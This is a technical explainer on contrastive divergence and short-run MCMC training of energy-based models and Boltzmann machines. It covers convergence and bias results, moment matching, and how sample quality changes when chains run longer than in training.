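- The chi-squared distance between the true distribution and the nominal density (a measure of how different they are) grows at most in proportion to the distance between their parameters.
- The chains mix at some minimum speed throughout the region. A number α below 1 expresses this speed, and smaller values mean faster mixing.
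- The moments after n steps have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and they change smoothly with the parameters.
- The learning rate is small enough, and n is large enough, for the model in question.

Under these assumptions, the long-run average of the CD parameters approaches θ* at a rate of about N^(−1/3). The number of steps n does not have to grow with N.

The proof depends on the error of the CD update becoming smaller near the right answer. If the current parameters are close to θ*, the data almost follow the nominal density, and a chain that starts at the data has little left to correct. Jiang and colleagues show that the average error is at most roughly

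A × N^(−1/2) + B × αⁿ × (distance from the ML parameters)

where A and B are constants. The true gradient is at least λ times the same distance, where λ is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood. If λ is larger than Bαⁿ, the gradient outweighs the error until the parameters are very close to the ML solution. Learning therefore has a fast phase, in which the parameters head for the ML solution, followed by a random walk around it. The random walk covers a smaller region when N is larger.

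Jiang and colleagues work this out for a two-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean and a correlation of 0.5. In this model, λ and α are both 0.67 and B is about 3. Three sampling steps give Bαⁿ = 0.89, which is too large, while four give 0.59. The theorem therefore covers CD-4 but not CD-1. In simulations of CD-4, the random walk began after about 500 updates with 100 examples and after about 1,000 updates with 10,000 examples.

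A companion paper, *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence with Annealed Learning Rate in Exponential Family* (Jiang, Wu and Wong, 2016), proves the same convergence rate for learning rates that decrease during training, as they usually do in practice.

### Reaching the best possible rate

Jiang and colleagues suspected that N^(−1/3) was not the best possible rate. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. The error of maximum likelihood falls as N^(−1/2), so the same reduction takes a hundred times as much. Glaser and colleagues later proved that CD can also achieve N^(−1/2).

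Their main result concerns online learning, which uses each example only once. The result requires fewer assumptions than the earlier theorem. For instance, the chain has to mix quickly only with respect to the moments and their products, not every function of the state. The number of steps must still be large enough for the curvature of the likelihood to outweigh the bias. With the constants of the Gaussian example, a slowly mixing chain with α = 0.996 would need more than 370 steps. Glaser and colleagues therefore say their results apply to a "long-run" regime.

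The analysis separates the bias of the CD update from its noise. Taking more steps removes the bias but not the noise from using one random sample in place of an exact average. To reduce this noise's effect, Glaser and colleagues average the parameters over the whole run and let the number of steps grow in proportion to log N. For large N, the variance of the result is then at most four times the Cramér–Rao bound, the theoretical minimum, which maximum likelihood attains. The typical error of CD is therefore at most about twice the minimum, and the total computation grows as N log N instead of N.

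Most practitioners go through their data many times, which complicates the proof because the parameters then depend on the same examples that start the chains. Glaser and colleagues obtain a rate of √(log N / N) for this case, only slightly slower than 1/√N.

### Why consistency does not contradict the bias

All these theorems assume that the data come from the model family. The training data therefore approach a reachable distribution as N grows, and this is the only general case in which CD is certain to have no bias. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton considered every possible data distribution, and almost none of those are reachable.

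The two-unit machine shows how much the assumption matters. If 10,000 training examples come from the machine itself, with w = 1.099, their proportions will differ slightly from its probabilities, so the CD-1 and ML fixed points will typically be about 0.003 apart. Sampling error alone puts the ML weight about 0.02 from the true weight. Both differences shrink as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of examples, so the bias never becomes the main source of error.

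Suppose instead that the examples come from the distribution used earlier, with a quarter 00, a quarter 10 and half 11. No weight reproduces this distribution. As the number of examples grows, the ML weight approaches 1.099 and the CD-1 weight approaches 1.270. More data make both estimates more precise but do not remove the gap of 0.171 between them.

Jiang and colleagues argue that MacKay's examples should not count as failures of CD, because the distance between the CD and ML parameters goes to zero as the data grow. This defence works only when the model is correct. One of their demonstrations cannot test what happens when the model is incorrect, because it uses a two-unit Boltzmann machine with one weight and two biases, and these three parameters can reproduce any distribution that gives all four states nonzero probability.

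For restricted Boltzmann machines, Jiang and colleagues only conjecture that CD ends in a random walk around one or more peaks of the likelihood. Glaser and colleagues leave models outside the exponential family to future work. The consistency theorems do not cover a neural network trained on photographs, because its energy function puts it outside that family and because photographs do not come from the model.

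### The objective and its missing term

With p₀ for the data distribution, pₙ for the distribution after n sampling steps and p∞ for the nominal density, Hinton's objective for CD is

KL(p₀‖p∞) − KL(pₙ‖p∞)

Sampling steps never increase the divergence from the nominal density, so this difference cannot be negative. It is zero when the data already follow the nominal density. Its gradient is

(average of ∂E/∂θ over the data) − (average of ∂E/∂θ after n steps) − Σₓ (∂pₙ(x)/∂θ) × log(pₙ(x)/p∞(x))

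Moving against the first two terms gives the CD-n rule. Hinton dropped the third term, which depends on pₙ(x), the total probability of arriving at x from any of the training examples. Computing that probability is impractical in a large model.

Williams and Agakov could calculate this term exactly in their Gaussian machine, where it was not always as small as in Hinton's simulations. At one of their parameter settings, it was about 80% as large as the CD-1 update.

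In the two-unit machine, dropping the third term changes where learning stops. For the example data above, the difference of divergences is smallest at w = 1.166, but CD-1's fixed point is 1.270, where the first two terms cancel and the third does not. When CD-1 starts from w = 0, every update after it passes 1.166 increases the quantity that Hinton designed the rule to reduce. Keeping the third term would still not give the maximum-likelihood weight, which is 1.099.

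### An update that is the gradient of no function

Sutskever and Tieleman proved in 2010 that the CD-1 update for binary restricted Boltzmann machines is not the gradient of any function, so CD-1 cannot be gradient descent on some other objective that nobody has written down.

If a smooth update rule is the gradient of an objective, the effect of parameter θ₁ on the update of θ₂ must equal the effect of θ₂ on the update of θ₁, since both are the same second derivative of the objective. A rule that changes θ₁ by −εθ₂ and θ₂ by εθ₁, for a small ε, fails this test because the two effects have opposite signs. It moves the parameters in a circle, and no objective can decrease all the way around a closed loop. The two-unit machine with a single weight cannot show this behaviour, because with only one parameter there is no pair of effects to differ.

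Sutskever and Tieleman constructed a regularisation term that makes CD-1 cycle forever, which shows in practice that CD-1 does not follow the gradient of an objective. If it did, adding the gradient of a penalty would give the gradient of a new objective. Each small enough step would lower that objective, so the parameters could never return to an earlier value. Sutskever and Tieleman also proved that the regularised rule has a fixed point for a large class of regularisation functions, but learning may not reach it.

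CD does follow a fixed objective for some combinations of model and sampler. Jiang and colleagues cite a result by Aapo Hyvärinen for Boltzmann machines without hidden units. If each CD-1 step redraws one randomly chosen unit, the average update follows the gradient of a pseudo-likelihood, which scores how well the model predicts each unit from the others. For the example data, this version of CD-1 stops at w = 1.386, the value that maximizes the pseudo-likelihood.

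| Criterion or rule | Weight | Nominal probability of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.099 | 0.500 |
| Smallest difference of divergences, fixed-order sweep | 1.166 | 0.517 |
| CD-1, fixed-order sweep | 1.270 | 0.543 |
| CD-1, one random unit (highest pseudo-likelihood) | 1.386 | 0.571 |

Hyvärinen found another such case for continuous data. With Langevin sampling, CD-1 becomes equivalent to score matching as the step size goes to zero. Score matching fits the slope of the log-density, so it does not need the normalising constant.

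### Contrastive divergence as a game

Yair and Michaeli (2020), in *Contrastive Divergence Learning Is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game*, derived the CD rule without dropping any term. They start a chain at a training example, run it for n steps, and give the whole sequence to a classifier that predicts whether it is in its original order or reversed. The classifier computes its prediction from the energy-based model and the sampler's transition probabilities, so it has no parameters of its own.

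Each round of training has two stages. First, the sampler generates chains with the current nominal density as its target. Then, with the sampler held fixed, one gradient step updates the model's parameters to improve the classification. If the sampler has detailed balance, the gradient of the classification loss is exactly half the CD-n expression for any n, and it depends only on the first and last states of the chain. The sampler then targets the new nominal density in the next round.

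At the start of each round, detailed balance makes the two orders equally probable under the model, so the classifier gives each a probability of one half and its loss is log 2, however good or bad the model is. Each update is the exact gradient of a loss, but that loss changes from round to round, so the derivation is consistent with Sutskever and Tieleman's proof. The derivation does not remove the bias, because the updates are the same as before and stop at the same parameters.

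Yair and Michaeli use the game to explain why CD keeps learning when some related methods stall. If a method contrasts the data with a fixed kind of noise, the classifier may soon separate the two easily, and the updates shrink while the model is still poor. CD draws its contrasting samples from the current model, so they become harder to distinguish from the data as the model improves.

The derivation also gives a correction for samplers that lack detailed balance, such as Langevin dynamics with a finite step size. The correction weights each chain by the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong order. Omer and Michaeli tested this on points scattered around a two-dimensional spiral in a ten-dimensional space, with a neural network as the energy and five Langevin steps per update. Uncorrected CD failed to learn the density, and it needed a learning rate ten times lower to avoid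 diverging. The weighting worked about as well as the usual accept-or-reject test.

A training procedure may therefore not follow its stated objective. Hinton's objective explains how he arrived at the CD rule, but predicting which model the rule will produce also requires knowing the exact update and the sampler, including the order in which it redraws the units.

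## Can a sampler that never converges be a valid model?

A sampler that stops long before converging can be a valid model in a limited sense, because its outputs can reproduce certain averages of the data exactly. The nominal density with the same parameters usually does not, and in some cases that density does not exist.

Nijkamp and colleagues (2019) studied short sampling runs that start from noise. They kept the sampler, with its fixed number of steps K, as the finished model and used the density only to guide the sampling.

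### Matching moments with a short run

Nijkamp and colleagues call the result "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" but argue that the sampler is still a valid model of the data.

Their argument is simplest when the energy is a weighted sum of fixed features, E(x) = −θ·h(x), where θ is the vector of weights and h(x) could be the filter responses of a pretrained image network. Let q be the distribution of the sampler's outputs after K steps from noise. Learning stops when the average of h over q equals its average over the data. Maximum likelihood (ML) instead matches the average of h under the nominal density to the data average.

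This argument requires only that the sampler always starts from the same distribution and follows the same procedure. The nominal density does not have to be the chain's stationary distribution. A run that is stopped early can still produce outputs with the right averages, because learning adjusts the parameters until it does.

In a deep network where every layer learns, the moments are the averages of ∂E/∂θ, one for each weight. The functions being averaged change during training, so nobody can list in advance which image statistics will match at the end.

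### The geometry of matched moments

For fixed features, Nijkamp and colleagues compare two sets of distributions. Ω contains every distribution with the same average features as the data, and Θ contains every nominal density that the parameters can produce. The ML density, p_ML, is the only distribution in both. The short-run distribution, q, is in Ω, while the nominal density at the short-run parameters, p\*, is in Θ but generally not in Ω. The chain starts from noise and moves towards p\*, but it stops before reaching p\*, when its distribution is q.

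The distances between these distributions follow from the definition of KL divergence. Let H(p) be the entropy of p, which is the average of −log p(x), and let ĥ be the average features of the data. For any p in Ω and any pθ in Θ,

KL(p‖pθ) = −H(p) − θ·ĥ + log Z(θ)

Only the first term on the right differs between members of Ω. Writing the same equation for p_ML and subtracting gives

KL(p‖pθ) − KL(p_ML‖pθ) = H(p_ML) − H(p)

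If pθ is p_ML itself, the second divergence is zero, so KL(p‖p_ML) = H(p_ML) − H(p). A KL divergence cannot be negative, so p_ML has the highest entropy of all the distributions in Ω. For the short-run distribution, the two equations give

KL(q‖p_ML) = H(p_ML) − H(q)

KL(q‖p\*) = KL(q‖p_ML) + KL(p_ML‖p\*)

The second line resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths. Nijkamp and colleagues draw two recommendations from these results. The first is to start the sampler from uniform noise, which has the highest possible entropy, so that q keeps as much entropy as possible. The second is to take as many steps as compute allows, because KL(q‖p\*) shrinks as K grows and neither term on the right can exceed it. The second recommendation is only a heuristic, since the divergence is certain to shrink only for fixed parameters, and training with a different K changes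 them.

The two-unit machine from the earlier sections provides a check. Suppose each unit starts on or off at random and the sampler makes one sweep. The data are again a quarter 00, a quarter 10 and half 11. The result of the sweep depends on the start only through unit two, which is on half the time in both the noise and the data. Short-run training therefore stops at the CD-1 weight, 1.270, and its sampler produces the same output distribution as CD-1. KL(q‖p_ML) is 0.0032 and KL(p_ML‖p\*) is 0.0037. Their sum, 0.0069, equals KL(q‖p\*).

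The KL divergence from the data is 0.227 for the sampler and 0.206 for the nominal density, even though only the sampler gives 11 the right probability. The state 10 makes up only 14% of the sampler's outputs, compared with 25% of the data, and this error adds more to the divergence than the nominal density's error on 11. A sampler that matches the moments can therefore fit the data worse than the discarded density.

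Many distributions share the same moments, and short-run training has no separate rule for choosing among them, so the result depends on the initialization, the update rule and the number of steps. The classical choice is the one of these with the highest entropy, but sampling from it by MCMC can take prohibitively long. *MGD* (2026), short for Moment Guided Diffusion, is designed to sample from that distribution with a guided sampler that does not have to reach equilibrium.

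### Images from 100 steps

Nijkamp and colleagues tested short runs on the image collections CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals), CelebA (faces) and LSUN Bedroom. They trained on 40,000 images from each and used 100 Langevin steps in both training and generation. For comparison, they used a variational autoencoder (VAE) and DCGAN, an early generative adversarial network.

They measured image quality in two ways. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many categories. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares features of real and generated images, and lower values are better.

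| Measure | VAE | DCGAN | Short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | 4.28 | 6.16 | 6.21 |
| FID, CelebA | 79.09 | 32.71 | 23.02 |
| FID, LSUN Bedroom | 183.18 | 54.17 | 44.16 |
| Reconstruction error, CIFAR-10 | 0.0421 | 0.0407 | 0.0387 |
| Reconstruction error, CelebA | 0.0341 | 0.0359 | 0.0271 |
| Reconstruction error, LSUN Bedroom | 0.0440 | 0.0592 | 0.0272 |

The reconstruction errors come from a task that a converged chain could not do, because its output no longer depends on the starting noise. A short run's output still depends heavily on that noise. In the trained models the energy gradient also dominates the random part of each step, so the sampler acts almost like a fixed function from noise z to image M(z). To reconstruct a given image x, Nijkamp and colleagues adjusted z by gradient descent to minimise the squared difference between x and M(z). The table reports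 the error per pixel on 1,000 held-out images.

They also blended two noise images, z₁ and z₂, with weights ρ and √(1 − ρ²), which keeps the variance of the noise constant. As ρ moved from 0 to 1, the generated face changed smoothly from one person to another, and the faces in between looked realistic.

More steps gave better images. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, FID improved from 213.1 at 5 steps to 63.8 at 100. However, much of this improvement came from reducing the noise that Nijkamp and colleagues added to the training images to stabilise learning. Longer runs needed less of this noise to remain stable. With the noise level fixed at 0.10, FID improved from 182.5 at 10 steps to 132.5 at 100. At 0.05, it improved from 92.1 at 25 steps to 83.2 at 100.

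The energy surface also became steeper with shorter runs. The average size of its gradient along the chain was 0.49 for models trained with 100 steps and 7.78 for those trained with 5. A chain with fewer steps has to move further per step to get from noise to an image.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) reports an FID of 3.82 on ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels for an energy-based model trained with 40 Langevin steps per update. A diffusion transformer of similar size scored 9.62 without guidance (a technique that steers generation more strongly towards the requested category) and 2.27 with it. The sampler accounts for only part of the improvement since 2019. Aligning the internal features of a smaller version of the model with those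 of an existing vision network reduced its FID from 42.8 to 19.9.

### Repeating the training protocol

Nijkamp and colleagues explain why a short run can match the data, but not how far the match extends to other ways of sampling. Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, answered this by separating the nominal density from the chain's remaining memory of its start:

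distribution after k steps = nominal density + Λ(k, start)

The term Λ is the sum of the decaying components from Yuille's analysis of contrastive divergence, so it approaches zero as the number of steps, k, grows. It also depends on the starting distribution, the update rule and the parameters. The decomposition requires a chain that satisfies detailed balance and can reach any state from any other.

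Multiplying by ∂E/∂θ and summing over all states turns this into a statement about moments:

moment after k steps = nominal moment + R(k, start)

Here R is the contribution of Λ to the moment. Training stops when the moment after k steps equals the data moment. At the fixed point, therefore,

data moment = nominal moment + R(k, training start)

The nominal density misses the data moment by exactly R. Now suppose someone uses the trained parameters with a different start and k′ steps. The equations above give

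moment in use = data moment + R(k′, new start) − R(k, training start)

If the user repeats the training protocol, the last two terms cancel and the moments match. If the user runs the chain forever instead, only the second of these terms remains, and it can be large when the chains used in training were much shorter than the mixing time.

Agoritsas and colleagues state in Theorem 3.1 that samples from a model that has reached a fixed point reproduce the data's moments only if they are generated with the same start, update rule and number of steps as in training. Strictly, this is the only protocol certain to match, but another could also match if its two correction terms happened to cancel.

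This also applies to contrastive divergence (CD), which starts its sampler from the training examples. A user can reproduce the data's moments by restarting from those examples, but the outputs would mostly be slightly altered copies of them. Starting from noise avoids this problem, and anyone can draw fresh noise without the data.

### A Gaussian example

Agoritsas and colleagues calculate the effect exactly for Gaussian models. In one dimension, the data have mean zero and variance c, and the energy is Jx²/2. If J is positive, the nominal density is a Gaussian with variance 1/J. Learning adjusts J until the variance of the samples equals c.

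They treat Langevin dynamics as continuous in time, so k is now a length of time. In the notation used earlier, one step of size ε takes a time of ε²/2, and a run with k = 1 corresponds to 200 steps of size 0.1. If the chains start with mean zero and variance v₀, the variance of their outputs is

1/J + (v₀ − 1/J) × exp(−2Jk)

The first term is the nominal variance, and the second is the decaying correction. Setting the sum equal to c and rearranging gives the condition for the fixed point:

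c − v₀ exp(−2Jk) = (1 − exp(−2Jk)) / J

The solutions for data with variance 1 are:

| Starting variance v₀ | Training time k | J at the fixed point | Nominal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.797 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.314 | 3.19 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | no valid density |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.539 | no valid density |
| 4 | 1 | 1.309 | 0.76 |
| 1 (same as the data) | any | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the sampled variance at the end of the training time is exactly 1. When all the chains start at zero, they have to spread out quickly, so learning makes the energy too flat and the nominal density too wide. When they start with variance 4, they have to contract, so learning makes the energy too steep. Chains that start with the variance of the data already have the right variance, so learning doesn't distort the energy. CD is an example of this last case, which agrees with Williams and Agakov's finding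 that CD is unbiased in their Gaussian machine.

With a flat energy, the Langevin noise alone adds a variance of 2k. At k = 0.5 this already supplies the required increase of 1, so J settles at zero. Then exp(−E) is constant on an infinite line and cannot be normalised. At smaller k, J must be negative so that the energy pushes the chains outwards. In general, a valid density requires k > (c − v₀)/2.

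Agoritsas and colleagues state that learning diverges below this limit, but their proof, which is correct for this equation, shows that J converges to a negative value. At a fixed time, the sampled variance falls steadily as J rises, so exactly one value of J gives the right variance, and learning moves towards it. The sampler can therefore reproduce the data's variance even when its parameters define no density.

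For the model trained with v₀ = 0 and k = 0.6, the sampled variance depends on the running time as follows:

| Running time | Sampled variance |
|---|---|
| 0.6, as in training | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.69 |
| Infinite | 3.19 |

Changing the start or the rule breaks the match too. If the chains start at the data instead of at zero and run for 0.6, their variance is 1.69. If they start at zero and the user turns off the Langevin noise, every output is zero. (The same dependence on running time appears in trained image networks, where Agoritsas and colleagues found the best FID at the training length.)

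In several dimensions, each principal direction of the data has its own J, provided the starting noise is uncorrelated across these directions. Suppose three directions have variances of 0.5, 1 and 1.8, and training uses k = 1 with every chain starting at zero. The nominal variances are then 0.51, 1.26 and 9.3. The short run reproduces all three data variances, but the nominal density overstates the largest by a factor of more than five. If the starting distribution is correlated across directions, the nominal density can also have the wrong principal directions.

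### Limits of the match

Training guarantees that the sampler agrees with the data only on the matched moments. Suppose half the data in the Gaussian example are −1 and half are 1. They have mean zero and variance 1, so learning stops at the same J. The sampler produces a bell curve, with about 68% of its outputs between −1 and 1, where there are no data. The average of x⁴ is 3 for the sampler and 1 for the data. ML would do no better, because its nominal density is the same bell curve.

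Running the chains to convergence during training therefore does not improve the matched moments, and Agoritsas and colleagues found no general rule for whether it improves other statistics. The error comes partly from stopping the chains early and partly from the limits of the model, and these two errors can add up or cancel, depending on the statistic.

In one experiment, samples also did well on statistics outside the training objective. Agoritsas and colleagues generated data from a 7 by 7 Ising model, a grid of units with values of −1 or 1 in which neighbours tend to agree. They trained Boltzmann machines on these data from random starts, using different numbers of sampling steps (k), and then sampled each machine for the same number of steps as in its training. Machines trained with one step gave samples as good as those trained with 50, as measured by the pairwise correlations that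 training matches, correlations among four units, and an estimate of entropy based on gzip file compression. However, one-step training recovered the true couplings between units very poorly. With two or more steps, the learned couplings still contained useful information about the data. The test was favourable because a Boltzmann machine with the right parameters can reproduce the Ising model exactly.

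Matched moments also cannot show whether a sampler has learned to generalise. A program that returns randomly chosen training images has the same moments as the training set for any choice of features.

Training must also have a fixed point, and short sampling runs can rule one out. In the two-unit machine, one sweep from random starting values gives the state 11 with probability s × (0.25 + 0.5s), where s is the probability that a unit comes on when its neighbour is on. This probability stays below 0.75 however large the weight w is. If 80% of the training examples are 11, the weight therefore grows forever, although maximum likelihood would stop at exp(w) = 12. A second sweep raises the limit to about 0.94 and restores the fixed point.

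Nijkamp and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for image models with few steps, and it is one reason they add noise to the training images. The samples then match the moments of the noisy images.

Both analyses assume that learning reaches a fixed point, which it may not do even if one exists. Agoritsas and colleagues show that if training stops early, each moment of the samples differs from the same moment of the data by the amount of the remaining update. When this difference is small, running the sampler for a slightly different time may remove it for any one moment. Suppose the Gaussian model with v₀ = 0 and k = 0.6 has only reached J = 0.5. Its variance is 0.90 at the training time of 0.6 and reaches 1 at a time of 0.69. As J approaches 0.314, the time at which the variance reaches 1 moves back to 0.6.

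Short runs can also slow learning. Near the fixed point of this model, the error in J shrinks only 56% as fast per update as it would with exact sampling. Training therefore needs more updates, which use up some of the computation saved on each one.

### When people still need the density

Whether short-run training is acceptable depends partly on how the parameters will be used. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) argues that models trained with very short chains are not true energy-based models of the data, because long sampling does not lead to the data distribution. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp and colleagues themselves reject calling such a model an approximate density of the data. In their two-dimensional examples, the short-run samples reproduced the data distribution but the learned density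 did not. In their 2019 paper, they still describe learning a valid energy-based model as the eventual goal.

For someone who only wants new images, the disagreement is largely about what to call the model. It matters more to a scientist who wants to learn about proteins or genomes from the parameters. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) accepts that short runs can produce fast and accurate generators, but warns that the large gap between the nominal density and the data undermines interpretation of the parameters. For interpretation, it recommends training with chains that mix properly. Decelle and colleagues believe most published work on restricted Boltzmann machines has used fewer steps than the mixing time.

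Persistent chains do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) analysed a solvable model in which one persistent chain runs alongside learning. In part of the parameter range, if the chain moves too slowly relative to the weight updates, learning settles on a biased model. A user also has no simple protocol to repeat, because the chain's state depends on all the earlier parameter values.

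Lee and colleagues use both the sampler and the energy function. They note that a fixed start, step size and number of steps give a well-defined output distribution, but they call their sampler biased because it does not reach the nominal density. They use the energy to detect unfamiliar images, assuming that these have higher energy than familiar ones. Moment matching does not justify this assumption, because it concerns averages over the sampler's outputs, not the energies of individual images from elsewhere.

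The evidence for this use is therefore experimental. Across four collections of unfamiliar images, the energy ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one about 72% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. The best diffusion model in the comparison averaged 60%, but it beat the energy-based model on one of the four.

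## What happens when a trained model is sampled for longer than in training?

If the training chains were too short to mix, sampling for longer usually makes the outputs worse. Training fitted the distribution produced by these short chains to the data, but extra steps move the samples towards the nominal density, which was not fitted. If the chains did mix, extra steps do little harm.

### Oversaturated images

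In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp and colleagues trained neural-network energies with 100 Langevin steps from noise. After 100 steps, the samples looked like real photographs. They also ran much longer chains on a model of flower photographs, starting from real images and using an accept-or-reject test to correct the error from the finite step size. The flowers turned into oversaturated images with far lower energy than the training data. The model's nominal density therefore puts most of its probability on images that look nothing like flowers.

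They found the same defect in every earlier model of this kind that they examined, regardless of where its training chains started. Earlier researchers had presented short-run samples, which looked fine, as if they came from the nominal density.

Nijkamp and colleagues describe each training update along two axes, one of which is the average energy of the data minus the average energy of the samples. When this difference is negative, the update tends to steepen the energy surface, so the next samples reach lower energies. When it is positive, the update tends to flatten the surface. In stable training the two alternate. A long series of steepening updates can make the energy gradient grow without limit, and a long series of flattening updates can reduce the energy to a constant.

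The other axis is whether the chains have converged to the nominal density by the end of each run. Nijkamp and colleagues found that convergence determines whether long-run samples look realistic, but only the energy difference affects the stability of training and the quality of short-run samples. Stable training and good short-run samples are therefore not evidence that the chains have converged.

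Training tends towards the non-convergent outcome because it can change the size of the network's gradient. Suppose the typical distance from a noise image to a real one is R, and each chain takes L steps. If the Langevin noise is weak, the network learns a gradient that moves the chain by about R/L per step, in nearly a straight line. Doubling L halves the movement per step, so the chain ends in the same place and mixes no better. The update evaluates the energy only at the data and at the chains' end points, so nothing directly raises the energy of images beyond those end points along the path. A chain run for more than L steps continues downhill past the data. In the Gaussian example with a starting variance of 4, the chains similarly had to contract, and the learned energy was too steep.

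### Training for realistic long runs

Nijkamp and colleagues then trained what they believe were the first such networks with realistic long-run samples. They changed several settings together:

| Setting | Realistic short runs only | Realistic long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each chain | Fresh noise | Where an earlier update left it |
| Steps per update | 100 | 500 |
| Langevin noise | Off | On |
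| Step size ε | 1 | 0.015 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Plain stochastic gradient descent |

The size of the noise matters most, and it should roughly match the spread of the data in their narrowest direction. The energy gradient then has to be strong enough to hold the samples in place against the noise, so its strength can no longer depend only on how far the samples must travel. In two-dimensional tests where this spread was 0.15, training with ε = 0.125 gave a density close to the true one. Training with ε = 0.01 gave a density that was much too concentrated, although those runs also used fewer steps and a different initialization.

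Chains can also start from noise and converge, but this took about 20,000 steps per update, 40 times as many as with persistent chains. Training fails when chains start at the data with too little noise in each step, because each step then moves downhill in energy. The samples easily reach lower energy than the data, and repeated updates flatten the energy until it is constant. Nijkamp and colleagues suggest that this may be why, to their knowledge, nobody had trained such a network with contrastive divergence (CD).

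The chains in their long-run test start at real images or persistent samples and rarely move between very different kinds of image. The test can therefore show that a realistic image remains realistic, but not that the density gives each kind of image the right share of the probability.

### The best running time is the training time

Decelle and colleagues studied the effect of chain length more systematically in restricted Boltzmann machines. They started every training chain from random values and ran it for k steps, with k between 10 and 10,000. Their main experiments used 10,000 black-and-white MNIST images of handwritten digits and machines with 500 hidden units. They updated each machine about 200,000 times and saved copies of its parameters during training. They later ran sampling chains with these saved parameters from random starts, in some cases for nearly 200,000 steps.

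They compared the samples with real digits by measuring correlations between pixels and the strength of coarse and fine detail. They also checked whether an image's nearest neighbour was equally likely to be real or generated. Finally, they compressed a mixture of real and generated images with gzip, because samples that lack variety compress too well.

For fully trained machines, all these measures were best when the running time was about k. Agoritsas and colleagues' result on repeating the training protocol explains this for the moments that training matches, but here measures that training does not match directly were also best at about k.

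With k = 100, for example, the samples after 118 steps were good and included all ten digits in fair proportions. After nearly 200,000 steps, almost all were vertical 1s, whether the chains started from noise or from real digits. A machine trained on clothing images produced too many trousers and shoes in long runs, and one trained on faces produced darker and darker faces.

Decelle and colleagues report nine datasets but list eight. They varied k for the digits, human genome data and one set of faces, and used k = 100 for the rest. The same peak appeared throughout, except that one measure of image detail did not work well for the faces.

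The peak appeared only later in training, after about 1,000 updates with k = 10 and about 100,000 with k = 10,000. Before then, sample quality levelled off as the chains ran longer and did not fall. Long sampling can therefore degrade a machine's samples late in a training run even if it did not do so earlier in the same run.

Short training chains were a good choice for someone who only wants samples. Peak sample quality hardly depended on k, but training took less than an hour with k = 10 and about two days with k = 10,000.

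### Testing for equilibrium from two starts

Decelle and colleagues ran one set of chains from random values and another from training examples, then plotted the same measure of sample quality against running time for both sets. Chains that have reached the nominal density no longer depend on where they started, so the two curves should merge and stay level. The time at which they merge is an estimate of how many steps the machine needs to reach equilibrium.

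After discarding roughly the first 10,000 steps, they also measured how long a chain's state stays correlated with its earlier states. A chain typically takes a few times this correlation time to reach equilibrium.

Both times grew as training went on. The number of steps needed passed 10 after about 1,000 updates, 500 after about 10,000, and 10,000 after about 100,000. Machines trained with k set to 10, 500 and 10,000 reached their quality peaks after roughly the same numbers of updates, which is good evidence that insufficient mixing causes the peak.

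The mixing time sometimes rises abruptly. In the genome data, which record 805 genes in 5,008 people, it was between 10 and 50 steps for roughly the first 3,000 updates. It then rose above 10,000 steps, and even the longest training chains no longer reached equilibrium. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* describes sharp peaks in the mixing time whenever a machine learns a new mode (a separate region of high probability). Data with distinct clusters are especially difficult because a chain must cross the improbable states between them.

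If the curves for chains started from the data and from random values stay apart, at least one set of chains has not converged. But the curves can also merge before either set has converged. Suppose the data are half 00 and half 11, but poor training has given a two-unit machine a nominal probability of 0.9 for 11 and 0.1 for 00. Suppose also that 01 and 10 have an energy 7 higher than 00, so the chains rarely cross between 00 and 11. After one pass, half the chains in each set are at 11, and after ten passes the figure is 50.4% for both. The curves coincide and look level, but the chains would need thousands of passes to come close to 90%.

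### High likelihood without a single digit

Decelle and colleagues also compared three ways of starting the training chains, each with ten steps per update. They then sampled all three machines from random values:

| Start of training chains | Estimated likelihood of the data | Samples from random values |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (CD-10) | High | No digits, even after 100,000 steps |
| Where the last update left them (persistent CD) | Very high | Digits, but only after a very long run |
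| Random values | Very low | Digits after 10 steps, later too many 1s |

The CD-10 machine assigns a high probability to real digits but cannot produce one from scratch. The machine trained from random values produces digits through the ten-step procedure, but its nominal density describes the data poorly.

Adding steps to CD did not help until the number was very large. A machine trained with 100 steps per update (CD-100) also produced almost no digits from random values. When its chains started at real digits, they stayed close to them for about 3,000 steps and then drifted to shapes that were not digits. With 1,000 steps per update, CD worked well. Decelle and colleagues think this is because, early in training, 1,000 steps are enough for the chains to no longer depend on where they started, and by the time 1,000 steps are too few, the data have become a good starting point.

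The usual explanation for the failure is that training with short chains started at the data creates a separate low-energy well around each training example, with high barriers between the wells. Hinton warned in 2002 that such chains can miss probable states far from the data.

A machine can fail this way and still have a high likelihood, because likelihood depends only on the probability it gives the data. Suppose a machine distributes 1% of its probability correctly over digits and puts the other 99% on meaningless shapes. Each digit is then 100 times less probable than under a perfect model, which lowers its log-probability by log 100, or 4.6. For comparison, Salakhutdinov and Murray found a difference of 20 between machines trained with CD-1 and CD-3. A machine could therefore have a good likelihood and still produce a digit only once in 100 independent samples, even with perfect sampling.

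Training with persistent chains gave a better density but slow generation. On the digits, persistent CD needed about 1,000 steps per update to match the best samples from the machine trained with ten steps from random values.

### Why the small bias of 2005 did not carry over

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton found that CD-1 usually ends close to the maximum-likelihood model. Their machines had at most ten visible units, and chains mix quickly in small machines with moderate weights. In the two-unit example, each further sweep divides the error in the update by 16, so even one or two sweeps come close to a true sample.

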